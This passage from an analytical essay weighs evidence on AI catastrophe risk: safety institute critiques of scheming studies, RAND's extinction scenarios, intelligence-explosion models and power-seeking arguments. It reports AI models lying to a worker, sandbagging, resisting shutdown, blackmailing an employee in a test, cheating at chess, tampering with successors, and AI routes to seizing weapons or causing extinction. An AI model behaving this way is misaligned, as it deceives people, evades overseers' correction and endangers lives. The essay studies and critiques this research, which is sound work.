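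Form letters create a similar problem. If 500 people send the same letter, someone counting arguments should count it once, but someone measuring how well a campaign has organised should count all 500 copies.

Another difficulty is that machines did much of the counting. Carvão and colleagues asked a language model to assign each comment up to two of six worldviews, such as "accelerationist" or "safety advocate". In their trial, two models agreed on about 85% of these labels, but two models can agree on a wrong label. The list also had no label for people who think catastrophe unlikely, so someone who considers extinction impossible and someone who considers it a risk worth taking could both be labeled accelerationists.

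Small labeling errors matter most for rare views. Suppose that 2% of the 9,583 comments the researchers kept came from people worried about catastrophe, and that the model found them all but mistakenly gave 2% of the others the same label. The label would be correct for about 192 comments and wrong for about 188, so nearly half of the apparent safety advocates would be mislabeled.

A careful human check can help. For *When Models Disagree* (2026), reviewers labelled 40 comments unaided, then saw four models' labels and decided whether to change their own. This can reveal points a reader missed, though the reader may also defer to a model's confident label. The problem could get worse if officials rely on language models to summarise dockets. *DOCKET* (2026) reports that 60% of the claims models produced for American rulemaking were procedural, compared with 16% in human comments. A summary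 with the same bias would make policy objections look more common than they are and could omit the one comment that attacked P3.

Page limits affect what careful writers leave out. Bourgon had five pages, which was enough to state his case to the Senate but not to answer every objection to it. A company commenting on the Action Plan had fifteen pages, and had to choose between setting out the rules it wanted on exports, energy and copyright and discussing misalignment, which nobody had asked it to do. Its silence about the premises of AI risk arguments is therefore poor evidence of what it believes about them.

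These records are better for following one organisation as the question changes. Andreessen Horowitz left its co-founder's objection to P2 out of its letter against SB 1047, and in the passage Carvão and colleagues quote from its 2025 submission, the firm calls the danger a "speculative fear".

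## Assessments by safety institutes and government-funded researchers

A lobbyist can oppose a bill without deciding whether AI could kill everyone. But a minister who can fund only one team of testers must choose whether it checks AI models for hidden goals or for the ability to help make bioweapons, and so needs to know how good the evidence is for each danger. The minister benefits from a reliable answer whether or not a danger is real, because acting on a false alarm wastes money and ignoring a real danger may lead to deaths.

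In the incentive model, researchers who supply such answers have a large $R(a)$ for being right, partly in reputation. In Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*, a commentator who distrusted the loudest warnings admits that he doesn't know whom to trust instead. A friend recommended a report by RAND, which has long had close ties to the American government. He couldn't follow many of its assumptions but thought its proposals sensible.

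Legislators can create demand for risk assessments. Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022, and Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) wrote a RAND assessment in response. (This is Anu Narayanan, not the Princeton critic.) They examined AI alongside asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, pandemics and sudden climate change. Trade groups and campaigns have little reason to fund such a comparison.

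Safety institutes, however, have a stake in some of the answers. They exist because governments think AI may be dangerous, so an institute that found the danger imaginary would be arguing for its own closure. If it found the experiments poor instead, it would be making a case for better ones, which it could run. Institutes are therefore likely to criticise methods more readily than they deny risks.

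Governments also choose what the institutes study. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security, leaving out bias and freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected to the omission of bias. That June the United States turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that officials had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation. Neither complaint concerned P1 to P5, and the British institute went on studying whether AI systems might deceive the people overseeing them.

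### Lessons from a Chimp

In July 2025 twelve of the British institute's researchers criticised much of the existing work on that question. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), reviewed studies of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its makers didn't intend. Evidence of scheming would support P2, because the system would have such goals, and P4, because it would hide them.

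"Lessons from a Chimp" compares studies of AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The Gardners treated her like their child and, like parents, thought her remarkable. The psychologist Herb Terrace was also hopeful when he began working with a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, but he recorded every exchange and counted the signs. He found that trainers had been prompting Nim without knowing it. Nim's famous sixteen-sign "sentence" was a plea for an orange and had no grammar. The records fitted a duller explanation, that he signed more or less at random until food arrived. Funders abandoned the field after Terrace published his findings.

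Summerfield and colleagues find four similar faults in research on scheming. The table gives one example of each.

| Fault | Reported behaviour | Their objection |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on anecdote | GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and lied to him | A researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, and the prompts aren't public |
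| Missing controls | Models hid their abilities by giving wrong answers | Researchers had trained or instructed them to do so, so the result may show only obedience |
| Weak theory | Models told to finish a task and also to shut down sometimes kept working | The two orders conflict, and any pair of conflicting orders might produce the same wavering |
| Exaggerated language | Models "know" when someone is testing them | They recognised tests in transcripts, which doesn't show that they recognise their own situation |

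Researchers could test the third objection by telling a model to recommend one dessert, letting it learn that another is better, and measuring how often it wavers. If it wavers as often as it does over shutting down, the shutdown result is frightening mainly because of its subject. A large difference would suggest that shutdown itself matters to the model, as one would expect if P3 is true.

The critics accept some of the evidence. In a study of chess against Stockfish, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the positions on the board in 74% of games, which the critics agree is cheating. They object to the study's broader definition of a hack, which included unexpected moves, because a model that makes an odd move may be bad at chess.

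They make an error of their own in reporting how often models mentioned a hint they were given about the right answer. They first say models mentioned it in 20–30% of cases, and later that models failed to mention it about 20–30% of the time. These figures contradict each other, and the second makes the models look far more open. The error doesn't affect their general advice about controls, but it affects how worrying this result is.

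The paper says that the idea of scheming should be taken seriously, and it gives three reasons to think scheming possible, all of which support P2. Developers often reward the wrong thing by accident, models learn from text full of human schemes, and AI agents already adopt intermediate goals that nobody gave them. The researchers add that rigour matters here partly because such studies can influence policy. This is unusually direct support for the idea that a pending decision can make careful criticism more valuable.

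### How much the criticism weakens P2

Researchers whose work had been criticized responded in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* In one disputed Anthropic experiment, a model playing an assistant at an invented company blackmailed an employee over an affair. Lynch, who worked on the experiment, agrees that the team closed off other options until blackmail was the best way to reach the model's goal. But he denies that they told the model to blackmail anyone, because it could always have accepted being replaced. Evan Hubinger, who also worked on it, says the team made it very clear that this was a stress test, and that they shouldn't take all the blame if others misread it. Other researchers said the paper that raised the objections did not apply them to every study.

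Lynch is right that pressure is different from an instruction, since a model that resorts to blackmail under pressure has still done so without being told to. Hubinger's defence is also fair as far as it goes, because a crash test is useful even though few drivers steer into a concrete wall. But a crash test doesn't show how often cars crash, and Summerfield and colleagues mostly object to claims about how often models misbehave. They separate *capability*, what a model can do, from *propensity*, what it tends to do. The blackmail experiment is good evidence about capability.

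A calculation shows how much their criticism should change a reader's mind. Suppose that someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a harmful hidden goal, $G$, and then learns that it blackmailed somebody in a test, $B$. Bayes' rule gives the new estimate:

$$\Pr(G\mid B)=\frac{0.2\times\Pr(B\mid G)}{0.2\times\Pr(B\mid G)+0.8\times\Pr(B\mid \text{not }G)}$$

If a model with the goal would blackmail someone 90% of the time and one without it 30% of the time, the estimate rises from 20% to about 43%. If the story makes blackmail so likely that a model without the goal would do it 80% of the time, the estimate rises only to 22%. Better controls can therefore remove most of the increase, but they can't bring the estimate below 20% unless a model with the goal would blackmail less often than one without it.

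*Lessons from a Chimp* weakens some of the experimental support for P2 but gives little reason to think P2 is false. It also takes away some experimental support for P3, such as the shutdown studies, though Bostrom's reasoning about P3 never relied on them. It does not affect P1 or P5. It is mainly an evidence objection, but a much better one than those in the letters against SB 1047, because it offers a rival explanation for particular results and describes how to test it.

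The researchers are less convincing on misuse. They argue that a model able to scheme but not inclined to is less dangerous, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. That is reassuring only if those people mean no harm, since a fully compliant model would also help someone who wants to make a poison.

They anticipate the reply that officials should accept weak evidence because so much is at stake, and answer that the size of a danger shouldn't affect anyone's judgement of whether it is real. They are right about that, but the size of the danger still matters in deciding what to do, since by Price's reasoning even a small chance of a grave enough harm can justify precautions. They also concede that the comparison with apes is limited, because AI is improving quickly and chimpanzees weren't.

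A year later, on 4 August, the institute disclosed unauthorised access to GitHub, a code-sharing platform, during its own evaluation of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Schneier called the institute "a good group" and praised the lessons it drew. The complaint about invented companies and convenient affairs doesn't apply here, because GitHub is a real website, but the complaint about anecdotes still does, because one incident doesn't show how often models would do such a thing or what prompted it.

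### RAND's three scenarios

The British researchers studied what AI tends to do. A small team at RAND instead studied whether it could kill everyone if it tried, and published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. The report's lead author, Michael Vermeer, says in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he proposed the project himself, so it wasn't a response to an official demand. But two of the report's authors had worked on the assessment that followed the 2022 act, so an official demand may have helped indirectly by giving them practice with the subject.

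The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. A single counterexample would refute this, so they looked for one in three places.

According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the report at length, the RAND team considered a government giving AI a part in nuclear launch decisions, an AI deceiving leaders into attacking, and an AI seizing control of the weapons. None of these scenarios led to extinction. Vermeer writes that exploding all of the roughly 12,000 warheads would probably produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and that there are too few to irradiate all the world's farmland.

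A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually repopulate the world. To leave only 4,000 out of 8 billion, it would have to kill 99.99995%. The team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to that, but an AI would still have to find and kill the people in communities that had isolated themselves. They couldn't say whether this was likely and wouldn't rule it out.

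**Geoengineering.** Ordinary climate change wouldn't cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. A few hundred megatons, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat and a potential refutation of the hypothesis, but found it unclear what AI would add.

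From these cases they derived four conditions for an AI to cause human extinction. It would need to have that aim, control key physical systems, be able to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and have a way to keep running after its human maintainers had died. They concluded that the attempt would fail if any one condition was missing. Yet Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI that met all four, perhaps without meaning to. The Los Angeles Times columnist wrote that the team thought extinction threats probably should be ruled out, which goes further than Vermeer, who says it is "not absurd" to think AI could kill us all.

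This is one of the most detailed objections to the extinction half of P5, because it tests the claim that everyone dies against quantities that people can check. It doesn't address P2 or P3, since the team deliberately left aside whether an AI would try. The condition about aims is the weakest of the four. People have driven many species extinct without wanting to, by clearing forests for farms, and an AI that needed land and energy might treat us the same way. The report says that nobody could make enough of the gases unintentionally, because they would have to hide the operation from human observers, but an AI that had already taken control wouldn't need to hide it.

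The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that warns of such dangers, makes a related argument in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It notes that conquerors rarely kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. An AI that took control in a similar way could then kill everyone who remained over centuries, by any means it chose. The Observatory also asks why a superintelligence would limit itself to three methods that RAND's researchers had thought of.

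The first argument rests on a real gap in RAND's numbers, which don't cover permanent disempowerment, the other half of P5. But the Dutch example makes taking control look too easy. Germany already had an army in the country, and the Dutch could expect most of their people to survive an occupation. An AI would need soldiers, robots or willing collaborators, and people who expected it to exterminate them would have little reason to surrender. The question about other methods is also fair, though it can't refute RAND without an example. When a commenter on the same page asked for one, the reply was again about gaining control first.

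Vermeer also argues against halting AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits and shouldn't give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. This argument is hard to reconcile with his 2026 dismissal of extinction forecasts as "prophecies", because he needs at least a rough estimate of the danger to say that the benefits justify it.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more careful version of Vermeer's complaint about forecasts in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They argue that a government which restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a probability without a tested method behind it doesn't provide one. They don't object to forecasting in general. By their standard, RAND's scenarios are more useful to a legislator than anyone's probability estimate, because she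 can ask a chemist whether a factory could hide the gases. Vermeer takes the same approach in recommending fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the worst gases and better monitoring for pandemics, all of which would help whether or not AI ever became a threat.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley asked for a broader assessment. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated a member of the advisory panel for its 2026 edition. More than 100 experts contributed, and Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over its content. It makes no specific policy recommendations, so they had less reason than a lobbyist to choose evidence that suited a particular measure.

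Both editions of the International AI Safety Report say that experts disagree about loss of control. According to the summary of the first, published in January 2025, some experts consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and some consider it fairly unlikely but bad enough to deserve attention. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* says that the second edition again cautions that views on its likelihood vary widely.

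Statements like these mention that sceptics exist but don't give their reasons, and the reasons matter. One sceptic may doubt that AI will learn to carry out long plans, which is an objection to P1. Another may expect it to, but think its overseers would notice in time, which is an objection to P4. A test in which a model successfully ran a business for a year should worry the first sceptic but might not change the second's mind. The House of Lords committee, by contrast, had given a definite verdict and a date.

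The report's assessment of existing systems is more useful to sceptics. It concluded that these systems can't cause a loss of control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), which lists the abilities that would have to improve: long-term planning, hiding actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The conclusion is somewhat more credible because Bengio, who chaired the work, had signed the pause letter and had no obvious wish to downplay the danger. It will also date quickly, since the next model may do better on any of these abilities.

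All five items on that list are abilities, which institutes can test. Someone who doubts P2 could watch AI acquire them all and still deny that it would use them against people. To settle that disagreement, testers would also have to measure AI's propensity to do so, with the controls that Summerfield and colleagues asked for.

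## Philosophical papers on whether AI would improve itself explosively

Safety institutes can test existing AI systems, but P1 includes the claim that far better ones may come fast. In 1965, I. J. Good thought this speed was easy to predict. He argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beat people at all intellectual work could design better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

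Thorstad (2024) disputes that last step in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. The paper appeared in the journal Philosophical Studies, but he had circulated a version four months before the pause letter. In that earlier version, Thorstad (2022) called the growth assumptions behind the explosion "implausible". By 2024 he called them "undersupported", which better describes what he shows.

The dispute predates both versions. In 2014 the author Ramez Naam published the post *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears*. Hertling (2014) disagreed in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, but compared the question to estimating the number of alien civilisations, where nobody knows the probabilities well enough to multiply them.

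### What an explosion requires

Thorstad finds three claims in the work of Good, David Chalmers, Nick Bostrom and others. The first is that AI will become able to improve its own general intelligence. The second is that its intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period. The third is that this growth will continue until AI is so far ahead of humans that humanity's fate depends on it. Chalmers imagines a machine as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

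Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to the human level. That makes his objection quite different from Pinker's. He only disputes the growth, which a simple equation can describe:

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=c\,I^{\varphi}$$

Here $I$ is the AI's intelligence and $c$ sets the overall pace. The exponent $\varphi$ (phi) measures how much greater intelligence helps with the next improvement. Dividing both sides by $I$ gives a percentage growth rate of $c\,I^{\varphi-1}$, which rises with intelligence only if $\varphi$ is above 1.

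Suppose that $I$ starts at 1 and $c$ is 0.5 a year, so that growth starts at 50% a year whatever $\varphi$ is.

| $\varphi$ | $I$ after $t$ years | Time to double | Time to grow tenfold | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | $(1+t/4)^2$ | 1.7 years | 8.6 years | 122 years |
| 1 | $e^{t/2}$ | 1.4 years | 4.6 years | 13.8 years |
| 2 | $1/(1-t/2)$ | 1 year | 1.8 years | just under 2 years |

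With $\varphi$ at 2, intelligence becomes infinite after exactly two years. This is physically impossible, so the equation must stop applying at some point, but on these numbers AI passes the thousandfold mark less than a day before the two years are up. With $\varphi$ at 1, growth is exponential and never becomes infinite. With $\varphi$ at 1/2, the growth rate keeps falling.

The three curves are hard to tell apart early on. After six months, intelligence has risen by 27%, 28% and 33%, and no test of AI is precise enough to tell 27% from 28%.

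Lowering $c$ delays the explosion but does not prevent it. If $c$ falls to a tenth of its value, every time in the table becomes ten times longer, so the explosion in the last row comes after twenty years instead of two. To rule it out, a critic has to show that $\varphi$ is at most 1 or that it will fall that low before AI gets very far. Some believers in an explosion agree that this is the main point in dispute. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, identifies the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligence a machine gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

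### Five reasons for doubt

Thorstad first argues that the burden of proof is on those who predict explosive growth, because growth this fast, for this long, would be extraordinary and so needs extraordinary evidence. In 1960 a famous model projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Population growth really had accelerated in the past, but the acceleration didn't last. This is a good reason to start with a low estimate of $\varphi$, though it isn't evidence about AI.

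**Ideas become harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. He adds that clever machines would face the same problem, because the easy fish run out however skilled the fisherman is. If each improvement makes the next one harder, $\varphi$ is lower.

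**More computing power brings less than proportional gains in intelligence**, which also lowers $\varphi$. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but Thorstad doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance.

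If AI speeds up nine tenths of a process and can't speed up the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. A bottleneck that slowed every round of improvement equally would only lower $c$, but a bottleneck matters more as the steps around it get faster. In Thorstad's example, making the nine tenths twice as fast makes the whole process 1.8 times as fast, while making them a hundred times as fast instead of ten raises the overall speedup only from 5.3 to 9.2 times. More intelligence then helps less and less, so a bottleneck that at first only lowers $c$ eventually makes $\varphi$ fall.

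**Physical limits.** A shortage of energy or chip factories lowers $c$. The laws of physics instead put a ceiling on $I$, and the equation leaves that ceiling out. How reassuring this is depends on how high the ceiling is. If $I$ can't pass 1,000 and growth slows in proportion as it gets closer, the explosive case in the table still reaches 500 in about two years.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model that distinguishes how much a better AI helps research, how much harder further progress becomes, and how long an improvement takes to feed back into research. Roughly, the first two factors determine $\varphi$, and the delay affects $c$.

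### The case for an explosion

Chalmers defends the explosion with his proportionality thesis, that whenever a designer becomes more intelligent, its skill at designing other intelligent systems grows in proportion. If that were true, each generation of AI would improve on the last by at least the same percentage, which makes $\varphi$ at least 1. His evidence is that Alan Turing designed a computer while an average person designed nothing important, even though the difference in their ability was fairly small.

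Thorstad makes two good objections to the Turing example. First, Turing worked when computing was new and the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so his success is not evidence about the hundredth round of improvement. Second, the example is about skill at design, not intelligence. Plenty of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to invent a computer.

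Bostrom gives a more detailed argument, in which the rate of improvement is "optimization power", the effort that goes into improving an AI, divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that each further unit of intelligence takes. Once the AI does most of the work of improving itself, optimization power is roughly proportional to its intelligence, $I$. If recalcitrance also falls as $1/I$, the rate of improvement is proportional to $I^2$, so $\varphi$ is 2. Bostrom's version also counts the effort of human researchers, and in it intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

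Bostrom gives five possible reasons why recalcitrance would fall. Thorstad accepts that three are plausible (better emulations of human brains, larger stocks of knowledge and faster hardware) but says they would bring ordinary progress. He says Bostrom offers hope but no evidence for the other two, a single brilliant software insight and a shift to general reasoning. Thorstad's treatment of knowledge is now slightly dated. He doubted that absorbing the whole Library of Congress would suddenly produce superintelligence. Training on vast amounts of text hasn't done that, but it has greatly improved AI.

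Bostrom also appeals to history. He supposes that computers have doubled in capacity every 18 months while the effort to improve them stayed roughly constant, which would mean that recalcitrance has been falling as $1/I$. Thorstad replies that the effort grew. The research needed to keep chips improving at the same pace rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising and that Bostrom's model wouldn't even produce exponential growth.

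That conclusion doesn't follow from the figures. Recalcitrance is the effort per unit of improvement, but the eighteenfold rise is in the effort per doubling. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over the period. The last doubling took eighteen times the effort of the first but added more than a million times as many transistors, so the effort per added transistor fell enormously.

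The same figures can even support the case for an explosion. An eighteenfold rise in effort over 21 doublings means that each doubling took about 14% more effort than the one before. If AI did all the research on chips, and doubling the power of chips doubled the research it could do, each doubling would make the next one 14% harder but provide 100% more effort. In the equation, $\varphi$ would then be about 1.8.

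Thorstad can answer that doubling computing power doesn't double useful research. But $\varphi$ would fall to 1 only if the doubling added no more than 14%. His evidence from chess and Go doesn't settle whether the gain is that small, because players' ratings are on a compressed scale. In the usual Elo system, every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Nobody knows whether skill at AI research is more like the rating or the odds. Thorstad is right to ask believers what they mean when they say that one machine is a thousand times as intelligent as another, but he has to answer the same question to support his own argument.

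He writes early in the paper that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". His arguments support his more careful conclusion, that nobody should place substantial confidence in the hypothesis. A reader could accept that conclusion and still put the chance of an intelligence explosion at 5%.

### Measuring the feedback loop in 2026

When Thorstad wrote, AI did little AI research, so both sides had to argue from chips, crops and Turing. Economists can now begin to measure the self-improvement loop directly. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) replace intelligence with algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. They ask how much a 1% rise in efficiency speeds up further improvement. This is the same quantity as $\varphi$, with the same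 three cases: greater than 1, equal to 1 and less than 1.

Because nobody can observe that number directly, they multiply three others:

1. The return to research, which is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they put it at 1.
2. The extra research effort that comes from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into a single score.
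3. The points that developers gain from better algorithms, about 6.5 for each 2.7-fold rise in efficiency.

AI progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1, which requires each extra point to raise research productivity by at least 15%. The best available figure is about 9%. Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, and Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 points between a Claude model of February 2025 and a recent one. They think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. On this evidence, AI progress was not accelerating by itself, though they expect the gain per point to be rising.

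That result depends on estimates of the growth in efficiency, which vary. One estimate they cite is tenfold a year for the whole development process. They also cite a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive. The table shows the product of the three numbers for different combinations of values.

| Productivity gain from AI | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows tenfold each year |
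|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Fourfold | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only combining the highest figures gives a result above 1. The conclusion is probably right for now, but the margin is smaller than a reader might want on such an important question.

Even if progress accelerates, the acceleration might be limited. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI may get much better at work that computers can check quickly, such as coding and mathematics, without improving as fast at anything else. It may also speed up one part of AI research until the neglected parts hold back progress, producing a "growth spurt" that then stalls. AI companies could test this version of Thorstad's bottleneck argument with their own data.

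On 28 September 2026 a group including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic took the prospect more seriously in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They argue that if AI took over all AI research, one developer's existing computing power could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that companies now employ.

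Their main number is $r$, the return to research effort. It differs from $\varphi$, but if the AI workforce grows in step with AI's efficiency, $r$ exceeds 1 exactly when $\varphi$ does. They cite estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If $r$ stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

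This is evidence against Thorstad's view that rising difficulty would stop an explosion. It doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues, who measured a loop in which people still do much of the work. Chan and colleagues agree that productivity gains haven't reached the threshold yet, and they admit that there might be other obstacles. If the computing power that experiments need grows in proportion to the size of the largest models, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't cause an explosion. Nobody outside the companies knows whether it grows that way.

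Time is another obstacle, since training a leading model can take three months or more. If every round of improvement required a new training run, there could be at most four rounds a year, and intelligence could never become infinite in a finite time. But an AI that doubled its ability in each round would still be sixteen times as capable after a year.

According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. This share doesn't measure how much faster the work went. If the automated work had taken 26% of everyone's time and now took none, research and development would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The figures support the claim that full automation may be coming, but provide little evidence about what would happen afterward.

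CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports in *When AI Builds AI* that experts disagree on whether progress is more likely to accelerate or level off. They start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so they may interpret the same data differently, and more data may not settle the argument.

### What remains of P1

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "explosion". Cunningham and colleagues reserve the word for growth that becomes infinite in finite time. Chan and colleagues use it for years of progress made in months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a century of technological progress in a few years. Thorstad disputes that AI will pull ahead of people by several factors of ten, but he says in a footnote that weaker economic claims deserve serious consideration. If AI improved rapidly until it was ten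 times as capable as today and the rapid growth then ended, Thorstad would be right about the singularity, and P1 might still be satisfied.

If he is right, the first half of P1 still stands, since he doesn't argue that AI can't surpass people at strategic tasks. The "may come fast" claim becomes less likely, but only under a strict definition of "fast". He notes that if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, too slow for an explosion. Carlsmith's argument loses little, though, because twenty years is not a long time for a government that has to design a regulator, train inspectors and negotiate treaties.

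Thorstad knows this and names three difficulties for anyone who argues as Carlsmith does. (In other work he also disputes that AI would seek power at all.) First, slower growth gives rivals time to catch up and people time to react, so one AI is less likely to end up in charge. This objection to P4 is as strong as Schneier's hope of early warnings. Second, a less powerful AI might be unable to cause an existential catastrophe, which counts against P5. Even deliberately using every nuclear weapon would probably not cause one, as RAND's researchers also found, so hacking skill and money may not be enough.

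His third objection is about policy. If the danger is distant, safety research on current systems may be useless for future ones, and richer, better-informed generations can deal with the danger later. This objection was more persuasive before AI began doing some of the research at the companies that build it. Even steady growth can soon produce a dangerous system if it starts from a high enough level.

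Automation could also make P4 more plausible without an explosion. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they may lose the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them, and that a misaligned AI could tamper with its successors. Neither danger requires $\varphi$ to be above 1. Slower progress would give people more time to catch the tampering, but only if someone who understood the work was still checking it.

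## Philosophical papers on whether AI would seek power

How fast AI improves matters much less if it never tries to take power from people. In a 2024 survey in Philosophy Compass, Adam Bales, William D'Alessandro and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini treated two arguments for AI catastrophe as the main ones, one based on power-seeking and the other on an intelligence explosion, and Thorstad has argued against both.

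The argument that AI would seek power starts from two claims Bostrom makes in one sentence. The first is that certain means, such as survival, would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals. The second, which he says the first implies, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means. P3 and the 2024 survey's definition of instrumental convergence include only the first claim. Thorstad points out that the case for fearing a takeover also requires the second.

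In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) gives a reason why the second claim doesn't follow. Being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Whether an agent should pursue something depends on what the agent would have to give up, the chance of failure and the alternatives.

Some people have told Gallow that these costs would be low for a superintelligence. He replies that a cost is just something an agent doesn't want, so calling it low assumes something about the agent's desires. This is only partly right, because a machine that could make a billion dollars in an afternoon would give up less time to earn it than Gallow would, whatever it wanted the time for.

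### Whether any goal can go with high intelligence

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which separates intelligence from goals, depends on defining intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. To show how little such skill implies about goals, he borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Many people would call this irrational, but he could still plan very well, for instance by booking all his dental work for Tuesdays.

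Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in a 2022 paper that the catastrophe argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. In their view, an AI that could escape human control would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to think about which goals are worth having, but the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for the narrower skill of finding means to a goal. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) raises a related complaint, called the "wise fool problem", that theorists describe agents wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to respond to the reasons against doing so.

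The best reply is that P1 requires only skill at tasks that confer power, not general intelligence in this sense. The answer to Pinker applies here too, since understanding a reason doesn't create a motive to act on it.

The orthogonality thesis doesn't make an AI's goals unpredictable. Bostrom himself says that designers might succeed in giving an AI the goal they want, and that a digital copy of a human brain might inherit human motives. Gallow adds that an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to have any other particular goal.

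### Gallow's random desires

For the sake of argument, Gallow grants that an AI's desires are random and asks what it would then tend to do. (He drafted the paper on a fellowship run by the Center for AI Safety, which had issued the extinction statement.) He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and represents its desires by giving every possible course of events a random value. He makes three assumptions about these values:

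1. No course of events has a higher expected value than any other.
2. Each value is as likely to be above that expectation as below it by the same amount.
3. Learning how much Sia wants some courses of events reveals nothing about how much it wants the others.

Sia then chooses the act with the highest expected value.

If Sia faces a single decision between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the acts are. For example, Sia is as likely to prefer leaving humanity alone as to prefer destroying it. With three or more acts, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. The value of an act with many possible outcomes is an average of the values of those outcomes, so it is rarely very high or very low, and only an act with a very high value is likely to beat several others.

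Suppose one act has a guaranteed outcome, while each of two others is equally likely to lead to any of four outcomes. If the values of the outcomes are normally distributed, Sia chooses the guaranteed outcome about 40% of the time and each of the other acts about 30%. This bias has little to do with power and may even count against Sia making itself cleverer, since Sia can't predict what it would choose afterwards.

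The second bias, towards **keeping later choices open**, appears when one decision leads to another. In an invented example, an AI can either accept shutdown, or stay on and then pick one of four activities. The third column shows one possible set of desires.

| First choice | Second choice | Value to one AI | Chance of being a random AI's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept shutdown | None | 0.6 | 20% |
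| Stay on | Count sand | 0.2 | 20% |
| Stay on | Calculate digits of π | 0.9 | 20% |
| Stay on | Plant trees | 0.4 | 20% |
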